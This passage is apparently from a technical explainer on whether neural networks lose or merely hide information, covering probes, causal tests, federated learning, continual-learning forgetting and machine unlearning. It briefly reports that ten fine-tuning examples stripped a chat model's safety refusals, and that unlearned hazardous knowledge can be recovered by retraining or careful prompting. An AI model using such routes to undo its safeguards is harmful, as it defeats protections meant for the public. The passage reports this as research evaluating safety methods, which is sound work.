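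After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the old accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. In the bracket task, the deletion cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy, even though a new probe could still read the bracket depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, the networks lost between 0 and 4.9 per cent. Many researchers would have concluded that these networks didn't use what the probe read. (An appendix gives much larger losses on parity, 19 per cent for one of the running-state designs and 32 per cent for the transformer, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

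Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, a 2020 method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction from the representation until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang also capped the number of deleted directions at 100, out of 128 in the representation. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

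In the table below, a loss of 1 means that the network fell to chance, and a loss of 0 that nothing changed. Mamba is one of the running-state designs. The figures are averages over four networks:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
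| Rearrangement, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and rearrangement, nine of the ten combinations of task and design had losses between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random directions. The representations therefore seemed essential, although they had seemed irrelevant after a single deletion.

For most of these combinations, though, the test result was almost guaranteed. The deletion took place at the network's last layer, and the probe predicted the same labels as the network. The readout from that layer is itself a simple classifier for those labels, so it will usually fail if no linear probe can predict them any more.

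The bracket task is more informative, because the transformer has three more layers after the one Jiang changed. Deleting 100 directions does too much damage to interpret, since deleting random ones also caused a loss of 0.59. But deleting 32 directions caused a loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random ones. This is good evidence that the later layers depend on the information in those directions.

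Conversely, one Mamba network still solved its task after iterative nullspace projection had made 23 deletions, although a new probe for parity was then right only 51.4 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The method removes only what linear probes can read, so the network may have kept parity in a non-linear form.

The method is harder to apply to larger networks. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million weights, then deleted up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional representations. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, the two models still lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. These losses varied a lot between training runs, and Jiang again deleted directions at or near the last layer.

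A deletion can also have no effect because the deleted direction carried almost no variation. Researchers usually rescale each number in a representation to have the same spread before they train a probe. To convert the probe's direction back to the original scale, they divide each weight by the original spread, which gives more weight to numbers that barely vary. In the larger Mamba model, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variation than a random one, so the loss of 0.02 per cent after its deletion doesn't show whether the model used that direction.

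A probe may also be most accurate at a different layer from the one where the model most relies on the information. In the bracket task, the probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but deleting the probe's direction hurt the model's performance most when done four layers earlier.

### When a causal test supplies the skill itself

Causal tests can also wrongly indicate that a network has a skill. Causal abstraction does this when it allows arbitrarily complex mappings between the network and an algorithm.

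*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* illustrates this with sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango", a sentence that begins "Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. The test has four steps:

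1. Run the network on two sentences and record a layer's representation of each.
2. Use a reversible function, the alignment map, to translate both into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate value.
3. Copy those coordinates from one sentence to the other, translate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with the swapped value.

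The researchers train the map to make the outputs match, then score it on new pairs of sentences. A linear map can do little more than find directions that already exist in the representation. A powerful non-linear map can perform the task itself, by working out the answer from the representation and then producing a vector that makes the network output that answer.

This happened in the experiments with Pythia models. The two smallest, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned to complete such sentences, but the non-linear maps still matched them to the algorithm. The non-linear maps also matched models of every size with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained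 model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

The proof behind these results doesn't cover untrained networks, because it assumes the network already solves the task. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, and that map could fit the known inputs and fail on all others. The experiments are more worrying, because the maps worked on sentences they hadn't been trained on. But in another task, which involved comparing pairs of vectors, the non-linear map failed for one of three algorithms, staying near 50 per cent, perhaps because it was still too small.

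A causal test needs a capacity control for the same reason a probe does. Researchers can repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If the map scores as well there, a high score on the real network is no evidence of a skill. Restricting the test to linear maps avoids much of this problem but can miss values that the network stores non-linearly. It is safer to try maps of several sizes and report each score next to the score on the random network.

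## How can one tell lost information from a mismatched output layer?

When further training makes a network worse at a task, its representations may have lost the information the task requires, or its head (the classifier's readout, usually a single linear layer) may no longer fit them. The difference matters because training a new head may take only a few examples, while relearning the representations may require repeating the whole training.

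### A network with two numbers

Suppose a network represents every input of class A as the point h = (1, 0) and every input of class B as h = (−1, 0). Its head, with weights w = (1, 0), computes the score w · h, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. It answers "A" if the score is positive. The classes are equally common, and the head gets every input right.

Further training rotates the representations by 90 degrees but leaves the head unchanged. Class A moves to (0, 1) and class B to (0, −1). The head scores both classes 0, so it gives every input the same answer and is right half the time. A fresh probe learns the weights (0, 1) and classifies every input correctly. If training instead moves both classes to (0, 0), the head and the probe both fall to 50 per cent accuracy, and no new head can tell the classes apart.

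| Where the two classes lie | Old head (per cent right) | Fresh probe (per cent right) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0): original | 100 | 100 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1): rotated | 50 | 100 |
| (3, 0) and (1, 0): shifted | 50 | 100 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0): collapsed | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3): a different network, with random weights | 50 | 100 |

The untrained network in the last row has the same scores as the rotation. A fresh probe's success is therefore evidence that something survived from earlier training only if a probe on an untrained network does worse.

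Real representations are noisy and rarely rotate by exactly 90 degrees. Suppose the inputs scatter around their class's point with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old head classifies a share Φ(cos θ / 0.5) of the inputs correctly, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. The old head's accuracy is 97.7 per cent without a rotation and 84.1 per cent after a rotation of 60 degrees, while a fresh probe stays at 97.7 per cent. If the classes instead move to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) with the same noise, the old head and a fresh probe both fall to 84.1 per cent.

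### Three ways around the old head

The fresh probe replaces the head and is usually trained on all the labelled data. Head-only retraining keeps the old head and continues to train it on a few examples, with every other layer frozen. The head can't learn much from a few examples, so a large gain from retraining it is better evidence than a fresh probe's high accuracy that the features were ready to use.

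A small gain is harder to interpret. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann point out in *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) that many boundaries perfectly separate a small set of stored examples, but most of them don't match the boundary between the full classes. A head trained on 20 examples per class may therefore do badly even with excellent features.

Linear translation leaves the old head unchanged. The researcher runs the same inputs through the old and new networks, fits a linear map T from the new representations to the old ones, and feeds the translated representations to the old head. In the example, T rotates the new representations back by 90 degrees. This method requires a copy of the old network but no labels.

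Translation looks like the most independent of these tests, but with a linear head it is a probe in disguise. Let the columns of H be the new representations, those of Z the old ones, and W the old head's weights. Leaving offsets aside, least squares gives

T = ZHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹,

so the old head, applied after the map, has the combined weights

WT = (WZ)Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹.

These are the weights of a linear probe trained on the new representations, with the old network's scores, WZ, in place of the labels. If the researcher fits T to the correct labels instead, the result is an ordinary fresh probe, because a suitable T can turn W into any linear classifier (provided that no row of W is a weighted sum of the others). Translation is a different kind of test from a linear probe only at earlier layers, where non-linear layers of the old network follow the map.

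### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Let A₀ and A₁ be the network's own accuracy before and after the damage, and P₀ and P₁ the accuracy of a fresh probe at the same two points. Then

A₀ − A₁ = (P₀ − P₁) + [(P₁ − A₁) − (P₀ − A₀)].

The first term, the decodability part, is the fall in the probe's accuracy. The second, the readout part, is the growth in the gap between the probe's accuracy and the head's. In the noisy example, the head's accuracy falls by 13.6 points in both cases. The readout part accounts for the whole fall after the rotation, and the decodability part accounts for all of it after the classes move together.

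Lanzillotta and colleagues use nearly the same quantities for networks that learn one task after another. They define deep forgetting as the change in probe accuracy on an old task, and shallow forgetting as the change in the network's own accuracy on that task. Shallow forgetting covers the whole drop, so the part due to the output layer is shallow forgetting minus deep forgetting.

They also give a reason to expect that a mismatch can turn into a loss of information. When they trained without any old examples, the average representation of an old class soon had almost no component in the directions that separate the current classes. What remained lay in other directions, much as in the rotation example. According to their theory, only weight decay still changes that remainder late in training, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the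 decay. With ηλ = 0.00001, half of it is gone after about 69,000 steps. The noise doesn't shrink in proportion, so the old classes gradually become harder to separate, even for a new head that could have repaired the mismatch earlier.

The split is bookkeeping and doesn't identify causes. It also assumes that both probes are equally close to the best possible one.

### Federated averaging

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. In the usual method, federated averaging, each client trains its own copy for a while, a server merges the copies by averaging their weights, and the clients start the next round from the merged model.

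The method works less well when clients hold different kinds of data. A client without pictures of deer can lower its training loss by never predicting "deer", and averaging passes some of this bias on to the shared output layer. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) compared the layers of ten clients with different mixtures of classes and found that the output layer differed most between them. Recalibrating that layer after training raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in three settings.

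*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) uses probes and related tests to examine the averaged model's internals. Ten clients trained a small image classifier with three convolutional layers for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. During local training, each client set all but about 0.1 per cent of its weights to zero, which makes the network easier to analyse. The researchers either spread the classes evenly across the clients or skewed them by an amount set by a parameter α, with smaller values giving more skew.

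They trained a linear probe on the last representation with the full training set. Separately, they retrained the model's own head on 200 images, 20 per class. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Data across clients | Model's own accuracy | Fresh probe | Head retrained on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
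| α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |

From even to extremely skewed data, the model loses 25.2 points and the probe only 3.8. The readout part is therefore 21.4 points, or 85 per cent of the drop. The study repeats the comparison with a second design (a ResNet), with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and with dense models that keep all their weights. Applied to its figures for even data and α = 0.05, the split gives:

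| Models | Total drop | Decodability part | Readout part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 25.2 | 3.8 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 25.5 | 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 17.3 | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small network, dense | 24.3 | 8.4 | 15.9 |

The dense models are the closest to ordinary practice, and they confirm the reported pattern. But the decodability part is more than twice as large as in the sparse version of the same network, with a third of the drop coming from features that a linear probe can no longer use as well.

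On the ResNets, the probe scored lower than a linear probe can. With even data on CIFAR-10, it got 54.0 per cent right, while the model's own head got 59.7 per cent. That head is a linear classifier on the same features, so the probe could have matched it by learning the same weights. The probe was probably undertrained, or else it overfitted. This doesn't affect the split if both probes fall short by the same amount, but nobody checked whether they do.

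### What 200 images can repair

The fresh probe learned from all 50,000 training images, with every class equally common. The clients had the same images, but split unevenly by class, so the probe's score includes whatever a head can learn from seeing the classes together. Retraining the head on 200 images gives it much less to learn from but still adds 10.2 points.

The researchers suspect some damage to the features because the retrained model remains 15 points below the original even-data model. But the same retraining lowered the even-data model to 65.9 per cent, so a fair comparison between the two retrained models gives a gap of 12.6 points. Part of that gap may come from too little training, since five passes over 200 images in batches of 16 make only 65 updates, and the skewed model's head needed to change more.

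In the dense models, this comparison comes out very differently:

| Dense models | Own accuracy | Head retrained on 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Even data | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| α = 0.05 | 49.9 | 60.7 |

The even-data model, meant as a control that would barely change, lost 11.5 points. Retraining evidently replaced a good head with a worse one, because 200 images were too few to fit it well. After retraining, the two models are only 2 points apart, whereas the probes with full data show a gap of 8.4 points. The small-sample test can therefore exaggerate damage to the features, as in the sparse models, or hide it, as here.

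### Did the features survive, or were they never needed?

The study's title describes the representations as "preserved". Supporting that claim would require a probe on an untrained copy of the same backbone (all the layers below the head). Neither the main text nor the seven appendices report such a probe or a control task, though a control task would have revealed little, since each image occurs only once.

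Results from other networks suggest that the omission could matter. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017) classified CIFAR-10 images with networks whose filters kept their random starting values. Accuracy was 66.5 per cent with one convolutional layer and 74.8 per cent with three, compared with 68.1 and 89.3 per cent with trained filters. Both random networks were more accurate than the federated study's probe on the skewed model, which reached 64.7 per cent, and the three-layer network was also more accurate than that study's even-data model.

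The comparison isn't fair, though. Gilbert and colleagues' networks had 1,024 or 2,048 channels per layer, while the federated study's had 64 to 256, and their best three-layer network gave the classifier about four times as many numbers. They also trained a scale and an offset for each channel and chose the best of many designs. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports lower accuracies on CIFAR-10 for two standard designs with random weights when only the final layer is trained, and suggests that earlier studies had trained more than that layer. With random weights, the federated study's own network could score well below 64.7 per cent.

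That unknown score, U, determines how much of the training's benefit survived:

share kept = (P₁ − U) / (P₀ − U).

With P₀ = 68.5 and P₁ = 64.7, the share is 87 per cent if U is 40, 55 per cent if U is 60, and zero if U is 64.7. So the loss of 3.8 points may be either a small part or most of what training added to the features.

This objection doesn't affect the claim about the readout, because the skewed model's head uses the features poorly whether they come from training or from random filters.

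### Translation between the two models

The study also translates features between the even-data model and the most skewed one. Its first method is a sparse autoencoder with a separate encoder and decoder for each model and one shared list of 2,048 features. The encoder of one model turns its representation into a few active features, and the decoder of the other turns these into a representation for the other model's head. Of the 2,048 features, 2,021 were active for both models. Using only those, the accuracies were:

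| Source of the features | Read by the even-data head | Read by the skewed-data head |
|---|---|---|
| Even-data model | 64.2 | 36.5 |
| Skewed-data model | 59.0 | 40.5 |

The even-data model's head does almost as well on the skewed model's features as on the even-data model's own. In the dense models, it scores 67.6 per cent on the skewed features and 70.2 per cent on the even-data features. This is evidence that the skewed features contain most of the information the even-data head needs.

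The researchers also argue that the skewed head is at fault because it fails even with features from the better model. But the decoder has to translate those features into what the skewed model itself would have computed for each image, so a perfect translation would give the skewed model's own accuracy, 43.1 per cent, wherever the fault lay. Even if the skewed model had mapped all cats and dogs to the same point, a good decoder would have done the same.

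The high overlap may also come partly from joint training, which rewards features that serve both models. The study doesn't test whether an untrained model would share as many features. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the test images and don't mention scoring it on any others, so it may have memorised some of the correspondence between the models.

Their second method is a linear map, based on the directions in which the two models' representations correlate most. The map raises the even-data head's accuracy on the skewed model's features from 12.7 to 66.3 per cent, and from 11.6 to 50.3 per cent for the ResNets. The researchers conclude that the features had moved to a different coordinate system.

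The low starting point is weak evidence of damage, because two separately trained networks can store the same features in different places even if both work well. The map followed by a linear head is also a linear classifier on the skewed features, so the experiment confirms the probes' result but is hardly separate evidence. Fresh probes on the same two models scored 64.7 and 49.4 per cent, within two points of the translated features.

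### Why a successful map can mislead

Translation at earlier layers is known as model stitching, and it can also give false positives. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, took a network that recognises grey handwritten digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy and a second network that had only learned to name the colour of blank patches. They trained a linear map from the second network's features into the first network's later layers, so that each of the ten colours produced a different digit. The combined network gave the assigned digit for every patch, although the patches contained no digits. Random noise around ten random centres worked too, because the map only needed ten separate clusters to match to the ten digits.

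The result depends largely on what the researcher fits the map to. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) distinguish three targets: the correct labels, the receiving network's outputs, and its activations at the point where the two networks join. They think the first two may be too forgiving. The third can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output.

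They also propose a check of whether two networks rely on the same cues. They adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They fit the map on such images, using the receiving network's responses to them as targets, and test it on real photographs. If the receiving network relies on other cues, it responds differently to the altered noise and the photograph, so the map learns the wrong targets and fails the test. With this check, networks that used different information no longer looked alike.

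An untrained network is also a useful control here. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that the early layers of an untrained network could replace those of a trained one with little loss of accuracy. A map that works at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the two networks learned the same thing.

### Circuits for classes the model never names

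The federated study's most striking claim is that the skewed model has working circuits for classes it never gets right. A circuit here is a subset of the network's 448 channels. To find one for a given class, the researchers put an on-off gate on every channel and trained the gates to predict the class with as few open channels as possible. They then measured sufficiency, the accuracy on that class with only the circuit switched on, and necessity, the accuracy that remains with only the circuit switched off. (A low necessity score means that the circuit matters.) Some results for the skewed model on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

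| Class | Model's accuracy | Circuit only | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Deer | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Aeroplane | 0.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Ship | 81.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Bird | 82.1 | 100.0 | 28.0 |

The sufficiency score uses only images of the target class. A network that answers "cat" to every image gets 100 per cent on cats, and closing the channels that favour the other nine classes may be enough to produce such a network. The study doesn't report how often the cat circuit answers "cat" to pictures of dogs, and without that figure, a score of 100 per cent is no evidence that the circuit can recognise a cat.

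Testing necessity doesn't help for cats and deer, because their accuracy is already zero and can't fall. The test is informative for ships, where removing 36 channels reduces accuracy from 81.0 per cent to zero, though removing 36 random channels would have been a useful comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, the small network still recognised 85.8 per cent of ankle boots and 81.3 per cent of bags without their circuits, so those circuits were not its only way of reaching the right answer.

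The probes are better evidence about the missing classes, even though the study gives only their overall accuracy. If the probe on the skewed model had classified no cats or deer correctly, it would have needed 80.9 per cent accuracy on the other eight classes to average 64.7 per cent. That would be surprising, since the probe on the even-data model averages only 68.5 per cent, so the skewed model's probe almost certainly classifies some cats or deer correctly.

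### What survives the objections

The best-supported result is that training a new last layer recovers much of the accuracy lost to skewed data. The probe's extra labels can't explain this on their own, because the same labels raised the accuracy of the model trained on even data by only 0.2 points. The last layer accounts for between 65 and 90 per cent of the drop in all five pairs of models. Retraining it on 200 images adds between 8.7 and 10.8 points to every skewed model, which is hard to explain if the features had become useless.

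The study's stronger conclusion, that the root cause is misalignment and not loss, fits the sparse models better than the dense ones. It also doesn't identify the kind of misalignment. In the two-number example, a shift hurts the old head as much as a rotation does, but a new offset is enough to repair it. The skewed model gets 82 per cent of birds right and no cats, which might be because the head favours some classes. Refitting only the head's ten offsets, one per class, would test this. If accuracy recovered, there would be no need to assume that the features had rotated.

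## Has a fine-tuned model lost a skill or stopped showing it?

A recovery test checks whether a fine-tuned model that fails an old task still has what the task requires. It briefly retrains the model on part of the task and scores it on the rest. Unlike head-only retraining, it usually updates all the weights, so it can repair faults anywhere in the network.

### The recovery test

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for a model that does worse on an old task but keeps the knowledge the task requires. To study it, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then trained a language model from random weights in three stages:

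1. The model read short biographies of 100,000 of these people.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from the biographies, such as where someone was born (Task 0).
3. It learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

In the first 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. Zheng and colleagues ran the recovery test on the model at many points in training, retraining it for one epoch (a single pass) on half of the Task 0 data and testing it on the other half. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100 per cent over those 150 steps and was still 96 per cent at the end of Task 1.

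The held-out half matters because a model can relearn any answer it sees again. Here, the attributes are random and independent, except for the employer's city, which is determined by the employer. Knowing one person's birthday therefore doesn't help predict another's. Blind guessing would get the exact birthday right about once in 67,000 attempts and the university once in 300.

The gap between direct and recovered accuracy remains when both are scored on whole answers. Direct accuracy during training counts only the first token of the answer, which can be easy to guess, since 115 of the 300 universities begin with "University of". Recovered accuracy requires the whole answer. When Zheng and colleagues scored direct accuracy on whole answers too, it was only 11 per cent at the end of Task 1.

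One epoch is also a lot of retraining. According to an appendix, Task 0 has six questions for each of 50,000 people. Half of that is 150,000 questions, or about 3,100 training steps, roughly 20 times as many as it took to cause the collapse. It is therefore essential to compare the retrained model with one that never learned the task.

In this experiment, that could mean two models. A model that never read the biographies should score near zero, because it can't deduce the answers. A model that read them but never practised answering questions might score very high, because the retraining would teach it how to answer. If it did score that high, the 96 per cent would show that the facts survived Task 1, but not that any practice from Task 0 did. Zheng and colleagues claim only that the facts survived, and their data support this.

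The control matters more for skills that a few examples can teach. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent. Its safety score fell from 100 per cent to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99 per cent. But ten refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse, and a model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. To interpret the 99 per cent, one would need to fine-tune a model with no safety training on the same ten refusals, and to test LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on harmless requests after its second fine-tuning.

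The recovery test updates every layer, so it doesn't show which layers are at fault. Zheng and colleagues suspect the lower ones. When they froze the lowest layers during Task 1, final accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11 to as much as 44 per cent. Mixing in 20 per cent of the old data raised it to 77 per cent.

### What hides the old facts

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trace much of the collapse to a single shift that all the old representations share. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although nothing about A reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall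 of A only declined slowly.

A much smaller network showed the same pattern. In this network, each fact i has an input vector, or key,

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

The vector μ is the same for all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how similar the keys are. In the transformer, the shared part comes from the similar wording of the questions about each person's hometown. When training corrects the answer for one new person, it also moves the representations of everyone else, because their keys contain μ too. If all the new answers lie in one half, these movements add up to a common shift towards that half, which favours the new answers over A's.

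The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose a representation consists of an individual part of length σ and, at right angles to it, a common shift of length s. After rescaling, the individual part makes up

σ / √(s² + σ²)

of the total length. With σ = 1, this is 1 without a shift and 0.32 with a shift of 3. At first the shift helps the model learn the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift gets in the way, and training shrinks it again. That makes the old facts readable too. In the small network, recall of A never recovered without normalisation.

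To test this explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the output scores over all of A's facts about one attribute, such as hometowns, and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. The correction is the same for every person, so it can't have supplied anyone's hometown.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on new facts and tracked whether it could still recall facts it already knew. When the new facts paired invented people with random answers, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then gradually declined. When the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers, recall never recovered. They think this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful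 and training doesn't undo it. If they are right, ordinary fine-tuning data, which is full of such patterns, will often leave old facts hidden. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

They could still bring back most of the hidden facts by removing the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit moves the weights back towards the original model, so some recovery is unsurprising. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than reverse some of the training.

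### Features that seem to disappear

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, look for forgetting in individual features. They trained image classifiers on one set of classes after another. After each task, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's representations, then used that same autoencoder on representations of the same images from later versions of the network. They count a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation on at least 5 per cent of the images. A feature that was active after the original task can have five outcomes:

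| Outcome | What happens in the later network |
|---|---|
| Retained | The feature is still active |
| Seemingly deleted | It is no longer active |
| Recovered | It was seemingly deleted, but is active again after translation |
| Decodable | Translation doesn't bring it back, but a probe predicts it with an F1 score above 0 |
| Lost | Translation doesn't bring it back, and the probe's F1 score is exactly 0 |

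The translation step is the same as with an old head, except that the translated representations go into the original autoencoder. Filus and colleagues fit the translation map on training images and apply it to test images.

They compared four training strategies. With CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes, accuracy on the first task changed as follows:

| Strategy | How it treats the old task | After the first task | After the second task |
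|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Ignores it | 93.3 | 66.9 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for it | 72.3 | 46.1 |
| DER++ | Replays stored examples and the old network's outputs | 93.4 | 85.6 |
| LwF | Trains the network to keep giving the old network's outputs | 91.4 | 90.8 |

SGD and EWC also had the most features that seemed deleted. But probes could predict the inactive features better with EWC and LwF than with SGD and DER++, even though EWC lost far more accuracy than DER++. Translation restored most of the lost accuracy for every strategy, but only LwF recovered fully. In a series of ten tasks, translation became less effective for the other three strategies as more tasks followed, so some of the damage was probably more than a linear change.

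Filus and colleagues found no lost features at all, but their definition makes a loss hard to find. The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct "yes" predictions, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of images where the probe missed the feature. It is zero only if the probe never makes a correct "yes" prediction. Suppose a feature is present in a share q of the images and a probe says "yes" at random for a share p. Its F1 score is then about 2pq / (p + q):

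| Share of images with the feature | Random "yes" at the same rate | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 per cent | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Even for the rarest of these features, random predictions on 1,000 images have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one hit, and one hit is enough for a feature to count as decodable.

A probe trained on random labels might score higher or lower than this. If the feature is rare, the probe may learn to predict "no" every time and score exactly zero. If the feature is present in half the images, the probe will predict "yes" about half the time and score around 0.5. The threshold therefore depends on how common the feature is as well as on whether the network still represents it.

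Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 score may mean that a feature is only marginally recoverable. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on images with the feature and on images without it. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent however rare the feature is, so this measure is a better basis than F1 for deciding what is lost, especially when compared with the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

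Even then, decoding a feature would not show that it survived, because a network that learned only the second task may also represent fur or wheels well enough for a probe to predict them. The study's robustness checks vary the random seed, the activity threshold and the autoencoder's settings, but none uses a network that never learned the first task.

### Unlearning as the hard case

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. It is harder to test than ordinary forgetting because the training rewards wrong or useless answers, and a model can give those without losing the knowledge.

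Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what would happen if the fact were different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had unlearned the date should end up with weights that don't predictably differ from those it has now. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero.

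Nobody can compute that for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a version of the recovery test. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them (T) and test it on the others (V). In each run, T has 628 questions and V has 157. For facts Llama 3 8B learned in pretraining, retraining on T restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on V, whichever unlearning method was used, among those that left other abilities mostly intact. Those methods had therefore hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

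Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It doesn't subtract what a model could score without the knowledge. If R and R₀ are those two accuracies, and N is the accuracy of a never-trained model after the same retraining, a stricter measure is

share recovered = (R − N) / (R₀ − N).

Suppose R₀ is 80 per cent and R is 70.4 per cent, so the recovery rate is 88 per cent. If the never-trained model can only guess among four options, N is 25 per cent and the share recovered is 83 per cent. If retraining teaches that model to rule out implausible options and N rises to 50 per cent, the share recovered is 68 per cent.

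Deeb and Roger note that this control works only if training on T does not help a model that never learned T or V. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that this condition easily fails. The researchers took a model that had never seen the facts to be forgotten and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a collection of facts about fictional people. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though these were about different people. A rise on held-out questions therefore does not prove hidden knowledge unless it exceeds the rise in a model that never saw the facts.

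Tests on invented facts have another weakness. Testers usually have to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught this way than on facts from pretraining.

Later studies vary in how well they separate remembering from relearning. *BLADE* (2026) retrains the model for one epoch on the forget set, the facts it was supposed to lose, and measures how many it recovers. Because the model sees those facts again, the test can't distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also retrains on the forget set, but compares the result with a model retrained without those facts. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the comparison model learned them, which suggests some trace remained.

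*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrains a model on two of five topics and tests it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 test questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. That is much less recovery than Deeb and Roger found, but 9 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 26 per cent. Comparison with a model never trained on the tested facts would show how much of the rise comes from better guessing.

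*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test but controls for accuracy before retraining. This accuracy differs between unlearning methods, so a small rise after retraining may only mean that a method had suppressed less in the first place. The researchers therefore compare versions that start with nearly equal accuracy and measure how accurate each is after retraining.

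Training new probes is a poor substitute for retraining the model here. RMU, one of the methods Deeb and Roger tested, disrupts a model's activations when a prompt concerns the forbidden subject. Probes on those activations perform badly, but carefully written prompts can still extract the information, so the weights can hold knowledge that a probe doesn't detect in the activations.

### Counting forgotten answers one by one

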